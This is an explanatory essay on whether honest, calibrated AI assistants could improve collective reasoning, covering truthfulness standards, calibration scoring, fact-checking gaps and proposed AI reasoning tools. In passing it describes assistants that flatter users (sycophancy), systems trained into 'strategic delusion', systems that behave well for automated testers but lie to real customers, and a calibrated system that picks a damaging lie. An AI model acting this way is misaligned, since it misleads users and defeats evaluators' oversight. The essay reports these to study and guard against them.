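# Honest AI and the Improvement of Human Reasoning

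## What honesty and calibration mean for an AI assistant, and what they are compared with

AI assistants are computer programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many people now ask them about health, politics and the news, and whether something they just read is true. This has started a debate about collective reasoning, which is how a society finds, checks, spreads and acts on information, and how accurate the resulting beliefs are. Some researchers think that assistants that are reliably honest and state their uncertainty accurately could support collective reasoning better than today's news and social media do. Others expect that people will trust these assistants too much, and that a few companies will end up deciding what most people believe.

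On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the site's own assistant, usually answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Suppose the post says that a town has closed ten of its twenty polling stations a week before an election. The town has actually closed two, but a local news site misread the council's notice and reported ten. The assistant searches, finds only that article, and answers that the town has closed ten stations, which is honest but wrong.

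*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful AI system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes, while an honest one asserts only what it believes. Checking truthfulness therefore means comparing a system's statements with the world, and checking honesty means comparing them with its beliefs. How truthful an honest system is depends on how accurate its beliefs are.

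One can reasonably ask whether a program has beliefs. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to it the beliefs that best predict what it does when working competently, and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. If the assistant sends one voter to a polling station that the post lists as closed, but tells another voter that the station is closed, the first answer suggests it believed the station was open. There is then a good case that the second answer was dishonest.

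An assistant can also mislead with true statements. "The council has confirmed closures ahead of the vote" is true, but it leaves the reader believing the post. Such a statement counts as honest under the strict definition. Evans and colleagues cover this case under "broad truthfulness", a wider standard that also includes being open about the limits of one's knowledge. In ordinary usage, though, "honest AI" also excludes misleading statements like this one, because it means a system that says what it believes and does not try to create false impressions.

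Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, two users might ask about the same story about polling stations, one adding that it is obviously voter suppression and the other that it is obviously fake. If the assistant has the same evidence in both cases and tells both users they are right, it is being sycophantic, and at least one of them has a false answer.

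### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and its accuracy. Of the claims a calibrated assistant makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Judging calibration requires many answers and a record of which were correct, because even a calibrated assistant will be wrong about one time in five when it is 80% confident.

A common way to score such a batch is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the probabilities the assistant stated, so lower is better.

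Suppose an assistant is right on six claims out of ten. If it states 90% confidence every time, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If it states 60% every time, the average falls to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, though its answers are no more accurate. The lowest average penalty for any fixed confidence level is at 60%, while 50% and 70% both give 0.25. Overstating or understating confidence therefore increases the average penalty.

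However, calibration alone doesn't help the user much. An assistant that says 60% about everything is perfectly calibrated in this example, but it doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Suppose instead that it says 100% on two claims and gets both right, and says 50% on the other eight and gets four right. It is still calibrated and still right six times out of ten, but its score falls to 0.20, and the user knows which two answers to rely on. For the polling stations, a useful reply would mention that there is one local report and no council notice to confirm it, and would give odds that reflect this.

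How the user treats a reply matters as much as the reply itself. Someone who looks no further is treating the assistant as an epistemic authority, meaning a source of knowledge whose word people accept without checking it themselves. This isn't foolish in itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone already depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. The difficulty is knowing which sources deserve that trust, and on which subjects.

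### What would count as better reasoning

Researchers can measure an improvement in collective reasoning in several ways. They can count how many factual questions people answer correctly, test how well people tell true headlines from false ones, check whether groups that disagree about politics agree on the facts, or look at decisions, such as how people vote or which treatment they choose.

One of these measures can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. For example, readers might believe 70% of the true stories they see and 30% of the false ones. After a campaign against misinformation makes them warier, they might believe 50% of the true stories and 10% of the false ones. Their belief in false stories has fallen by two thirds, but the gap between the two rates is still 40 points, so they are no better at telling true stories from false ones. If nine in ten stories are true,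 the share they judge correctly has fallen from 70% to 54%.

Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. In their own data from early 2026, Grok rated as true 51.4% of the user-questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Grok makes mistakes, so this is not an exact measure of how many posts were accurate, but it suggests that much of the doubt people express online is about things that are true.

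Agreement can mislead in another way. Before anyone asked the assistant about the polling stations, perhaps half the town believed the post and half did not. If everyone then asks and is told "ten", the whole town will agree on a wrong answer. A false belief may do little harm to people's decisions, though, since a voter who looks up their own polling station before leaving home will get to vote even if they believe the wrong answer.

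### Where people get their information now

Whether assistants would improve matters depends on what we compare them with. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that asked American adults where they look first for breaking news. Their preferred news organisation was the first stop for 36%, a search engine for 28%, social media for 19% and a chatbot for 1%. In 2018, the share for news organisations was 54%.

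More people get news from chatbots than turn to them first. In August 2026 Pew surveyed 5,166 American adults, and 15% said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Another 65% said they never do. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. Only 29% find it easy to tell what is true.

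The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it covers, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. Young people and people who already follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots this way. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, a request much like "@grok is this true?". Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

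News is a small part of what people ask about, though. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. The Reuters Institute surveyed nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States, for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. In that survey, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The 2025 survey covered only six countries, so some of the rise may come from the change in sample.

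Some people who never open a chatbot still read AI answers in their search results. Seven in ten American adults get news through search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*), and 77% come across AI summaries in their search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Many readers therefore see an AI summary between asking a question and reaching an article.

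In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, which is a little under half of those users. Self-reports like these can be much too high or too low.

### Fact-checkers and feeds

The professionals who answer "is this true?" for a living are few. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which keeps a worldwide count, found 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, notes that ten opened during 2025 while more than thirty stopped. Most are tiny. Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% have ten or fewer full-time staff. Fewer of them covered each topic than the year before, with climate science falling from 75.2% of organisations to 55.5%.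 (Their audiences, oddly enough, mostly grew.)

The best evidence on how much fact-checkers miss comes from Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*. Most research on fact-checking starts from the fact-checkers' own archives, which leave out whatever they ignored. Wack and colleagues instead started with 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that observers had logged on X (then Twitter) during the 2022 US midterm elections, and searched Google for a fact-check of each.

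They found a fact-check for 63 of the rumours, or 47%. The median fact-check came four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour were already up by then. Posts linking to fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation and nearly always spread among people on the same political side. Rumours about people being kept from voting, like the one about the polling stations, were checked least often, at 6 out of 32. The search may have missed some fact-checks because it covered only the first ten Google results and only outlets with a high credibility rating. But the United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, so fact-checks may well be rarer elsewhere.

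Volunteers fill some of the gap. Through Community Notes, X users write context for posts, and a note appears publicly only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren matched against the system's records, 3.3% displayed a note. This figure somewhat understates how well the system works, because X does not display notes that confirm a post, and many of these posts were probably accurate. Volunteers and professional fact-checkers also choose different posts to check. Among posts that the news agency AFP had already debunked, 20.5% of those on X carried a note, compared with 3.0% of those on Instagram, where the system is newer, according to Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking*. Meta, which owns Instagram, replies that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as its old fact-checking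 programme did.

All of this correction has to compete with the feed. A social network funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it favours the posts each user is most likely to click on, answer or share. Accuracy affects which posts it favours only when it changes how users respond, and a false post can be made more surprising than the truth.

Researchers dispute how much harm this does. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones on Twitter. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. We can't infer from such a short experiment what a decade of ranked feeds has done to a whole society. Better data would help,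 and the platforms hold most of it. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, asked platforms for random samples of public posts under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and only LinkedIn supplied one. No platform would share records of which posts earn money.

People take three broad positions on AI and human reasoning. Some think truthful, calibrated AI and tools for reasoning are worth building deliberately. Others think ordinary chatbots already draw people toward a shared set of facts. A third group thinks AI is more likely to make people dependent on it and give too much authority to a few providers (the companies that train or run the assistants), with benefits too small to make up for either. Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can address. Are today's assistants honest and calibrated, and do providers have a financial reason to keep them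 that way? Do conversations with them move people toward the truth, or toward whatever the assistant argues? How well does AI fact-checking work in public use, and do tools that stage debates or mediate between opponents help people judge? Can people tell when to trust an answer? What happens to a society's mistakes when a few companies supply most of its answers?

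## The case for building truthful AI and reasoning tools

Some people who hope AI will improve human reasoning think it will do so only if someone sets standards, builds the right tools and gets people to use them. Much of this thinking goes back to Evans and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that society hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than it holds people, and raise that standard as the technology improves.

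### Why machines could face a stricter standard

People lie much less than they could. Evans and colleagues attribute this partly to law, social norms and the market. A fraudster may go to prison, a known liar loses friends, and anyone who pays a hundred people to lie has to worry that one of them will talk. These pressures work less well on software. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a program. A program also doesn't risk losing friends, and a company can run a million copies of a dishonest sales assistant without needing accomplices who might talk. Because the assistant talks to each customer separately, it could mislead those who know least about the product and tell experts the truth, so the people most able to expose the lies would not hear them.

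A strict standard is also easier to enforce on machines than on people, and it does less harm. Checking everything a person says would take constant surveillance, and people sometimes have good reasons to lie, such as protecting their privacy. An AI system's statements are easier to record, and evaluators could check many of them automatically. Developers may eventually be able to build systems that can't lie even when their owners tell them to. Where a person would tell a protective lie, an assistant can decline to answer, as long as it declines every question of that kind so that the refusal reveals nothing. Evans and colleagues would consider exceptions under a court order for the few remaining cases, such as undercover police work.

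### Negligent falsehoods

Deciding what the rule should forbid is harder. A ban on all false statements would punish an assistant for unavoidable mistakes. A ban on dishonesty only requires the assistant to believe what it says, which leaves a loophole. If a company earns more when its assistant tells customers that a useless pill works, training can push the assistant toward believing that it works, and the assistant will then pass any test of honesty. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion".

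*Truthful AI* proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods" instead. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. An evaluator first estimates how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including facts that came out after the statement was made. The evaluator then looks at what other AI systems say in the same situation. For example, a sales assistant might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band of it. If nearly every other system in that line of business would have said something more accurate, or admitted that it didn't know, the claim was negligent. The assistant's own ability doesn't matter, because otherwise a company could escape blame by releasing a weak system.

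The assistant that repeated the mistaken article about the polling stations gave a false answer. If other assistants with the same article would also have answered "ten", the answer was not negligent. If most of them would have added that there was only one local report and that the council had not confirmed it, the unqualified "ten" was negligent because it expressed more confidence than the evidence allowed.

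Comparing systems with each other can fail if they all make the same mistake or share an incentive to slant their answers. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own systems for comparison, though they admit that doing this in many fields would be expensive.

A calibrated assistant, one that is right as often as it says it is, can still tell a well-chosen lie. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that gives 90% confidence to nine plainly true statements and one plainly false one. The system is perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten statements are true, yet it could choose the false one for the damage it does. Even with a calibrated assistant, then, someone has to check individual statements as well as averages.

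On questions that divide experts, such as how minimum wages affect employment, the evaluator would object only to overconfidence. An assistant could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Users can still press for more under this seemingly permissive standard. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask the assistant whether a day of their own research would greatly change their view. An assistant that has given a one-sided account must then admit it or state a clear falsehood, which the standard forbids. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification", and it works only if users think to ask and the assistant can assess its own answer well enough to reply.

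### Applying the standard and training systems to meet it

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule after release on particular statements that someone challenges.

Certification is difficult. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers, measuring that rate takes many thousands of realistic conversations, so much of the testing has to be automatic. A system might then behave well with automated testers and lie to real customers, or a company might submit one system and release another. Adjudicators work with real conversations, but mostly see the ones that made somebody suspicious. Using both certification and adjudication would cover some of the gaps.

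Developers would also have to train systems that can pass. When Evans and colleagues were writing, language models mostly learned to imitate text from the web, including its misconceptions. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, might tell a user that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A system trained to win clicks could be worse, since it might learn which false headlines attract the most clicks without its developers noticing. Evans and colleagues suggest training on curated text and on people's judgements of what is true, and searching for questions that make the system lie.

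Those methods only work while people can tell whether an answer is true, which gets harder as systems learn more than their supervisors. AI systems might help people check answers, for example through debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers might also learn to read a system's internal workings well enough to build a kind of lie detector. Both ideas were research proposals in 2021.

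Evans and colleagues accept that customers' preference for truthful assistants will push companies towards truthfulness, but they expect the market to supply too little of it. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice, and some of the benefit of truthful AI goes to people who aren't customers. They compare lying with corruption, which is far more common in some countries than in others, even though most customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms. Customer preference therefore can't be enough to remove corruption.

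### Who would decide what is true

A propagandist would want to control any institution with the power to rule on truth. Evans and colleagues raise this risk, citing the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and describe how it could happen. On some politically charged subject, people with an agenda get sympathetic judges appointed, and those judges make slanted rulings. Later judges follow the precedents and begin to rely on AI systems that earlier judges certified as truthful, so the slant outlasts the people who introduced it. Something similar could happen without bad intentions if an official view becomes entrenched and nobody re-examines it.

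Their main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, including opinions the adjudicators reject. They would also have adjudicators go back to the evidence instead of relying on precedent, and divide the work among several bodies, or among many volunteers, as Wikipedia does. They concede that with several bodies, some group is more likely to capture at least one.

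These safeguards would help against a slow drift, but much less against a government determined to control the answers, since it could repeal them. The caveats are also a problem, because an assistant that announces "the official adjudicators consider this false" before giving a correct minority view will persuade few people. So the proposal is strongest for statements that are plainly false and of little political interest, like the one about the hats.

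### From truthful systems to tools for reasoning

Besides avoiding falsehoods, AI could help people find things out. Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote *Truthful AI*, describes what this might involve in his January 2024 essay *Project ideas*. Societies can already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, but assembling that much evidence takes a lot of skilled work. If AI makes that work much easier, people could have overwhelming evidence on many more questions.

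AI also allows experiments that are difficult to run on people. A researcher can train a system only on text from before a certain date, ask it what happened next, and score the answers. Researchers can't make a human forecaster forget the last five years. Finnveden hopes that reasoning methods that do well on checkable questions will deserve some trust on questions nobody can check, such as those in ethics. But a method might predict election results well and fail in moral philosophy.

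Finnveden's later *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests a useful test for independent evaluators. ("Epistemics" here means how people work out what is true.) Evaluators could have people discuss a topic with an assistant and then quiz them on related questions. If those people did worse than others who had never talked to it, the assistant would be misleading them somehow, even if each of its statements was true.

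Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, has since turned these ideas into designs. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools in some detail.

**Notes on any web page.** A reader opens a page that repeats the story about ten closures, and a small card beside the claim explains that the council's notice lists two. One AI system has drafted the note and backed it with a longer report and sources. Another has predicted that a broad consensus of the page's readers will find the note helpful, which is the condition for displaying it. Readers then rate the note, and their ratings show whether the prediction was right. Predicting the ratings lets the note appear while the claim is still spreading. Forethought guesses that covering one tweet takes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce and companies bill for),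 or between 1 and 10 cents at late-2025 prices. Paying that for each reader of each post would be too expensive, but a note shared by a post's 10,000 readers costs at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

**Rhetoric highlighting** targets sentences that mislead without being false, such as "The council has confirmed closures ahead of the vote". The software breaks a text into its stated and implied claims, fetches the sources it cites, and looks for faults such as selective quotation, loaded language or a misreported study. It then estimates how serious each fault is and highlights the ones worth a reader's attention. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. The costs are higher here. Forethought assumes that a person reads 600 sentences in an hour and that the software makes five calls to a language model per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each. The resulting 3 million tokens would cost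 at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay that for an ordinary hour of reading, though it could be worthwhile for a government briefing or a front-page article.

Reliability-tracking software collects a public figure's past statements, takes a sample and sorts it into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model compares the claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and checks whether the person kept the promises on time. A reader might then learn that an economist is reliable on inflation but unreliable on elections. Forethought estimates that tracking one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which many readers could share. People would try to game the tool, for example by saying only obvious things or deleting predictions that failed, so it would also need to record how interesting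 their claims are and what they delete. Its method would need to be transparent, partly because people with bad ratings may sue.

**Tests of epistemic virtue** apply to the assistants. To measure sycophancy, a tester asks the same question twice, reversing the user's apparent opinion the second time. To find out whether an assistant favours the company that made it, the tester swaps the company names in an otherwise identical question. Testers can also score an assistant's calibration, or list every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one. Forethought doesn't expect most people to look up the results, but it hopes that journalists will and that developers will improve what they can measure.

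**Provenance tracing.** A reader clicks on "ten stations" and sees where the number came from. The post relied on a local news site, which relied on a council notice that gives the number as two. To do this for every claim, the software splits documents into single claims, follows their citations back, and guesses at the links where a writer cited nothing. It then gives each claim a reliability score based on the sources at every step, and checks for sources that only cite each other. If twenty outlets had copied the same article, the reader would see that there was only one source. Forethought considers this the most ambitious of the five. Language models would handle each step, so their errors could build up along the chain, and covering everything would be expensive.

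### Why lying might stop paying

Forethought expects AI to help individual readers, but it expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people choose to say. Because AI makes claims easier to check, readers learn of many more public lies, and the liars lose votes, sales or reputation. Once the expected loss from a lie exceeds the expected gain, telling the truth becomes the better policy.

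Forethought adds that a society can settle into either of two stable conditions. In one, lies are rare, so people investigate those they suspect, and exposure seriously harms the liars. In the other, everyone lies, so another lie is unremarkable and exposure does them little harm. Corruption works similarly. Better tools might therefore move a society from widespread lying to honesty, which would then sustain itself.

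The following model is an invented illustration of the argument, and the numbers in it are made up. Suppose a politician gains *g* by telling a lie instead of the truth, and loses *L* whenever a tool flags a statement as false. The tool flags a lie with probability *p*. It also makes mistakes, and flags a true statement with probability *f*. Lying brings in *g* − *pL* on average, while honesty costs *fL*. Lying therefore pays when

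*g* > (*p* − *f*)*L*.

Let *g* be 1 and *L* be 10. If the tool never flags a true statement and catches 15% of lies, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. This is more than *g*, so the politician does better to be honest. A fairly poor lie detector is enough here, which is the most attractive feature of the argument. But if the tool also flags 6% of true statements, honesty has less of an advantage, because honest politicians sometimes get flagged too. The right-hand side falls to (0.15 − 0.06) × 10 = 0.9, and the politician does better to lie.

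False alarms do further harm. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 statements are true. The tool flags 54 of the true statements and 15 of the 100 lies, so nearly four in five flags are wrong. Readers would soon learn to ignore them, and *L* would shrink. The same formula shows the effect of political capture. If a tool flags one party's statements equally often whether they are true or false, *p* equals *f* for that party, and the tool gives its politicians no reason to be honest.

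A tool's value also depends on how many people see its flags, and when. If a tool catches nine lies in ten but only one voter in six uses it, a given voter has a 15% chance of seeing a given lie flagged. Timing matters because a correction to a lie about polling stations has to reach voters before the polls close. Fact-checkers often took days to respond to rumours in the 2022 US midterms, and AI could plausibly be much faster.

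Some speakers will switch from false statements to misleading ones. In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, a companion essay on how AI could help or harm reasoning, Forethought expects politicians to respond to rhetoric highlighting with subtler language. It still thinks the net effect would be strongly positive, because it is hard to fake where a claim came from. That seems right for claims about documents and statistics, but it is less clear for insinuation, where there may be no claim to trace.

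### Why early choices might matter

The companion essay also explains why Forethought thinks this work is urgent. People with good information and methods are better at recognising which new sources and methods to adopt, so their reasoning tends to improve further. People with bad information are worse at this, so they may stay misinformed. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good reasoning building on itself. Its examples of people staying misinformed are cults that have members cut off relatives who question the group, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

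AI could strengthen both effects. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors in current models' answers can reappear in later models. Early assistants also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell. If people get used to flattery, there may be little demand for an assistant that corrects them.

Societies usually correct themselves. Propaganda takes many willing helpers, and the more a government distorts the facts, the more opposition it tends to provoke. People who have been fooled become warier and find new ways to check what they're told. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that AI weakens both protections, because a propagandist with AI needs fewer helpers and people adapt more slowly than the technology changes. There are limits, since some things can't be predicted and people aren't infinitely gullible, but Forethought thinks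 things could still become much better or much worse than they have ever been.

Finnveden also gives two practical reasons for starting early. A trustworthy institution needs a track record, which takes years to build. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know its conclusions. Today, supporters of rival parties could accept the same AI system as a fair judge of economic policy, because each side expects to be proved right. Once the system has ruled against one side, that side has a reason to call it biased.

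The historical examples show that good and bad reasoning can each sustain themselves. They don't show how often self-reinforcement outweighs correction, because Forethought picked cases in which it did. Most cults stay small, and the people around them keep their ordinary beliefs. So the argument makes lasting damage plausible but doesn't show that it is likely.

If early choices last, early mistakes will too. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or slanted tool wins people's trust first and keeps it, partly by recommending itself. As AI takes over more of the programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a persuasive fact-checking tool, including people with no interest in the truth. Forethought concludes that responsible developers should move early, since some tool will have the advantage of being first whether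 or not they act. It also wants outsiders to be able to inspect how each tool works. Even then, it may be hard to tell a good tool from a bad one. AI has become very good at programming partly because a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no similar check for whether an explanation is illuminating or merely satisfying.

### Whether people will want the tools

All of this assumes that people will use the tools, and Forethought admits that "most people won't care enough to proactively seek them out". Evidence on how people read news mostly supports this. Few people in the Reuters Institute's survey regularly click through from a chatbot to the original source, so few would explore a whole tree of sources. But large numbers of X users ask Grok to check posts, so people do seem to want claims checked when they only have to type one line in an app they already have open.

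This favours building the tools into existing platforms and browsers, one of two routes that Forethought suggests. The other is to sell them to experts. Few people look at data from weather satellites, but the public gets better forecasts because meteorologists do. Journalists with good provenance tools could help their readers in the same way. Platforms are less certain to cooperate, since a company that earns money from attention has little reason to put warnings on its most popular posts.

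A reader commenting on Forethought's companion essay raises a more basic difficulty, that most of the problem may be getting people to want the truth. When people feel threatened, much of what they say and believe serves to show loyalty to their group, and a tool that contradicts their side will look like an attack. A politician might even gain support from being flagged by a tool that the other side likes. In the illustration above, *L* would then be negative, and catching more lies would encourage them. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, fears that half of the public will consider any such tool left-wing and the other half right-wing, even if it is perfectly fair. This reader proposes training a separate model on entirely public data. That would help specialists look for bias, though most people would still have to trust the specialists.

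A few groups have started building these tools. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks, from July to October 2025, on pilot projects. One fellow's team wrote the first AI-written note to appear on X, according to Young's *World's First AI Community Note*. The team's notes were viewed more than 700,000 times in three weeks. AI systems now write about half of all Community Notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Of the five designs, this one has come closest to mass use, and it did so on a platform that already had readers and a rating system.

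Other projects are at an earlier stage. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists Hydrangea, by Zaria Jalan of the MIT Media Lab, which is meant to label social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. Forethought mentions early prototypes of reliability tracking. It is confident that developers could build several very useful tools with today's models, and thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has yet done the work. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, apparently from its staff, several of the 2025 fellows' projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support. The foundation had not decided whether to run the fellowship again.

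## The case that ordinary chatbots already draw people toward shared facts

In early 2026, the journalist Dylan Matthews, the philosopher Dan Williams and the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch each published a version of the argument that ordinary chatbots already help people agree on the facts, without special tools or new standards. If they are right, it matters less that few people would seek out a provenance tracer. ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, and many of them ask it factual questions anyway.

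### Printing, television and chatbots

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into converging and diverging media. Converging media bring people's beliefs about the facts closer together, while diverging media push them apart, usually by giving people more varied accounts of the world than they had before.

The printing press is Matthews's classic example of a diverging medium. It let Protestants spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics couldn't, but Matthews, following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, thinks its less obvious effect, letting readers compare books, mattered more. Copying by hand took so much work that scholars could do little more than preserve the texts they had. Once books were plentiful, a reader could lay several side by side and see that they contradicted each other. The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans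 did, but it couldn't stop people from making these comparisons. Matthews sees social media as the modern equivalent, since a ranked feed can give two members of one family incompatible accounts of the same event.

From the 1950s to the 1990s, three companies dominated American television news. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of their newscasts. A channel with dozens of rivals can gain by being different, but each network had only two and so had little to gain. The networks therefore made similar programmes, relied on the same official sources and kept to a narrow range of respectable opinion.

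Matthews groups chatbots with television. Developers train chatbots on similar, very large collections of text, so rival chatbots rarely disagree about basic facts. A chatbot also behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context, whereas a feed adapts to each user from the start. Power users can customise a chatbot heavily, but Matthews expects quick questions with little context to matter more to society.

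His main example dates from January 2026, when a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, who owns both X and Grok, claimed that she had "tried to run people over", as Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) recounts. X users asked Grok about the video, and it answered that she had not. It also told a user that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. Many of Musk's followers were displeased, but Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. (The answer about lethal force is partly a legal and moral judgement, so chatbots may be spreading more than shared facts.)

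The Argument gives further reasons to expect agreement. The leading developers hire from the same few thousand researchers. Newspapers and academic publishers make up a much larger share of the training text than of the internet, and later training teaches models to follow mainstream experts and avoid fringe positions. When a chatbot is wrong, it therefore tends to garble mainstream information and seldom repeats conspiracy theories. AI summaries in search results add to the effect. In a March 2025 study by Pew, users were half as likely to click on a link when a summary appeared, so for many of them one generated answer replaced a range of websites.

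The history of printing doesn't fit Matthews's categories neatly. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that early presses were expensive, needed a team of skilled workers and soon came under state control. Cheap popular print took another century to arrive. The Argument adds that printing standardised written English and made centralised record-keeping possible, which drew people together. Matthews accepts that the press alone couldn't convert peasants who mostly couldn't read. The effect of a medium evidently depends on who controls it and who can use it, as well as on how it works.

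Critics also doubt that social media caused polarisation. From Arse to Elbow notes that American polarisation began to rise in the 1970s, long before social media existed. Chatbots could still draw people together whatever first divided them, but they would also have to counteract older political causes.

### Why people might listen to a chatbot

Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and that chatbots will move some of it back. In a line that Matthews quotes, he writes, "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it". (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. The bureaus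 would have gathered facts by scientific methods and explained them to citizens.

Expert opinion is already easy to find on official websites, but many people ignore it. Williams thinks chatbots will do better, partly because they can address each person's own reasons for doubt. Suppose a parent believes that a vaccine caused their child's autism because the signs appeared soon afterwards. The parent can read in a leaflet that there is no link, but a chatbot can also explain that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children are vaccinated, and it can keep answering follow-up questions without tiring. Williams suggests that this helps explain why chatbots can persuade even some people who believe conspiracy theories.

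Politeness is another advantage. Williams writes that experts are often "biased, partisan, and simply annoying", in a passage the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times. People who feel that an expert looks down on them have a reason not to give way. A chatbot poses no such threat to their status, and Vox adds that most chatbot conversations are private, so users can change their minds without losing face. Grok's replies on X are public, however, so someone it contradicts in front of their followers may be just as embarrassed as if an expert had done it.

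Williams also argues that companies hoping to sell "expert-level intelligence" have a commercial reason to avoid partisan or false answers, which also bring lawsuits and bad publicity (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). A social network loses nothing when a false post attracts attention, whereas a law firm won't pay for entertaining but inaccurate case summaries.

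A company could try to sell accuracy to law firms and comforting answers to everyone else. Vox argues that this would be hard, because adding bias to a model tends to make it worse at useful work. The usual example is a 2025 update in which xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes. But one clumsy attempt is weak evidence that a careful one would fail.

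Smith's own argument relies less on experts. On social media, a Democrat mostly hears from other Democrats. A chatbot has learned from text written by supporters of both parties, so Smith expects its views to be closer to the country's average than to that of the user's friends. Any influence it has would then pull the user towards the middle. He hopes for a "Digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS newsreader whom much of the country once watched.

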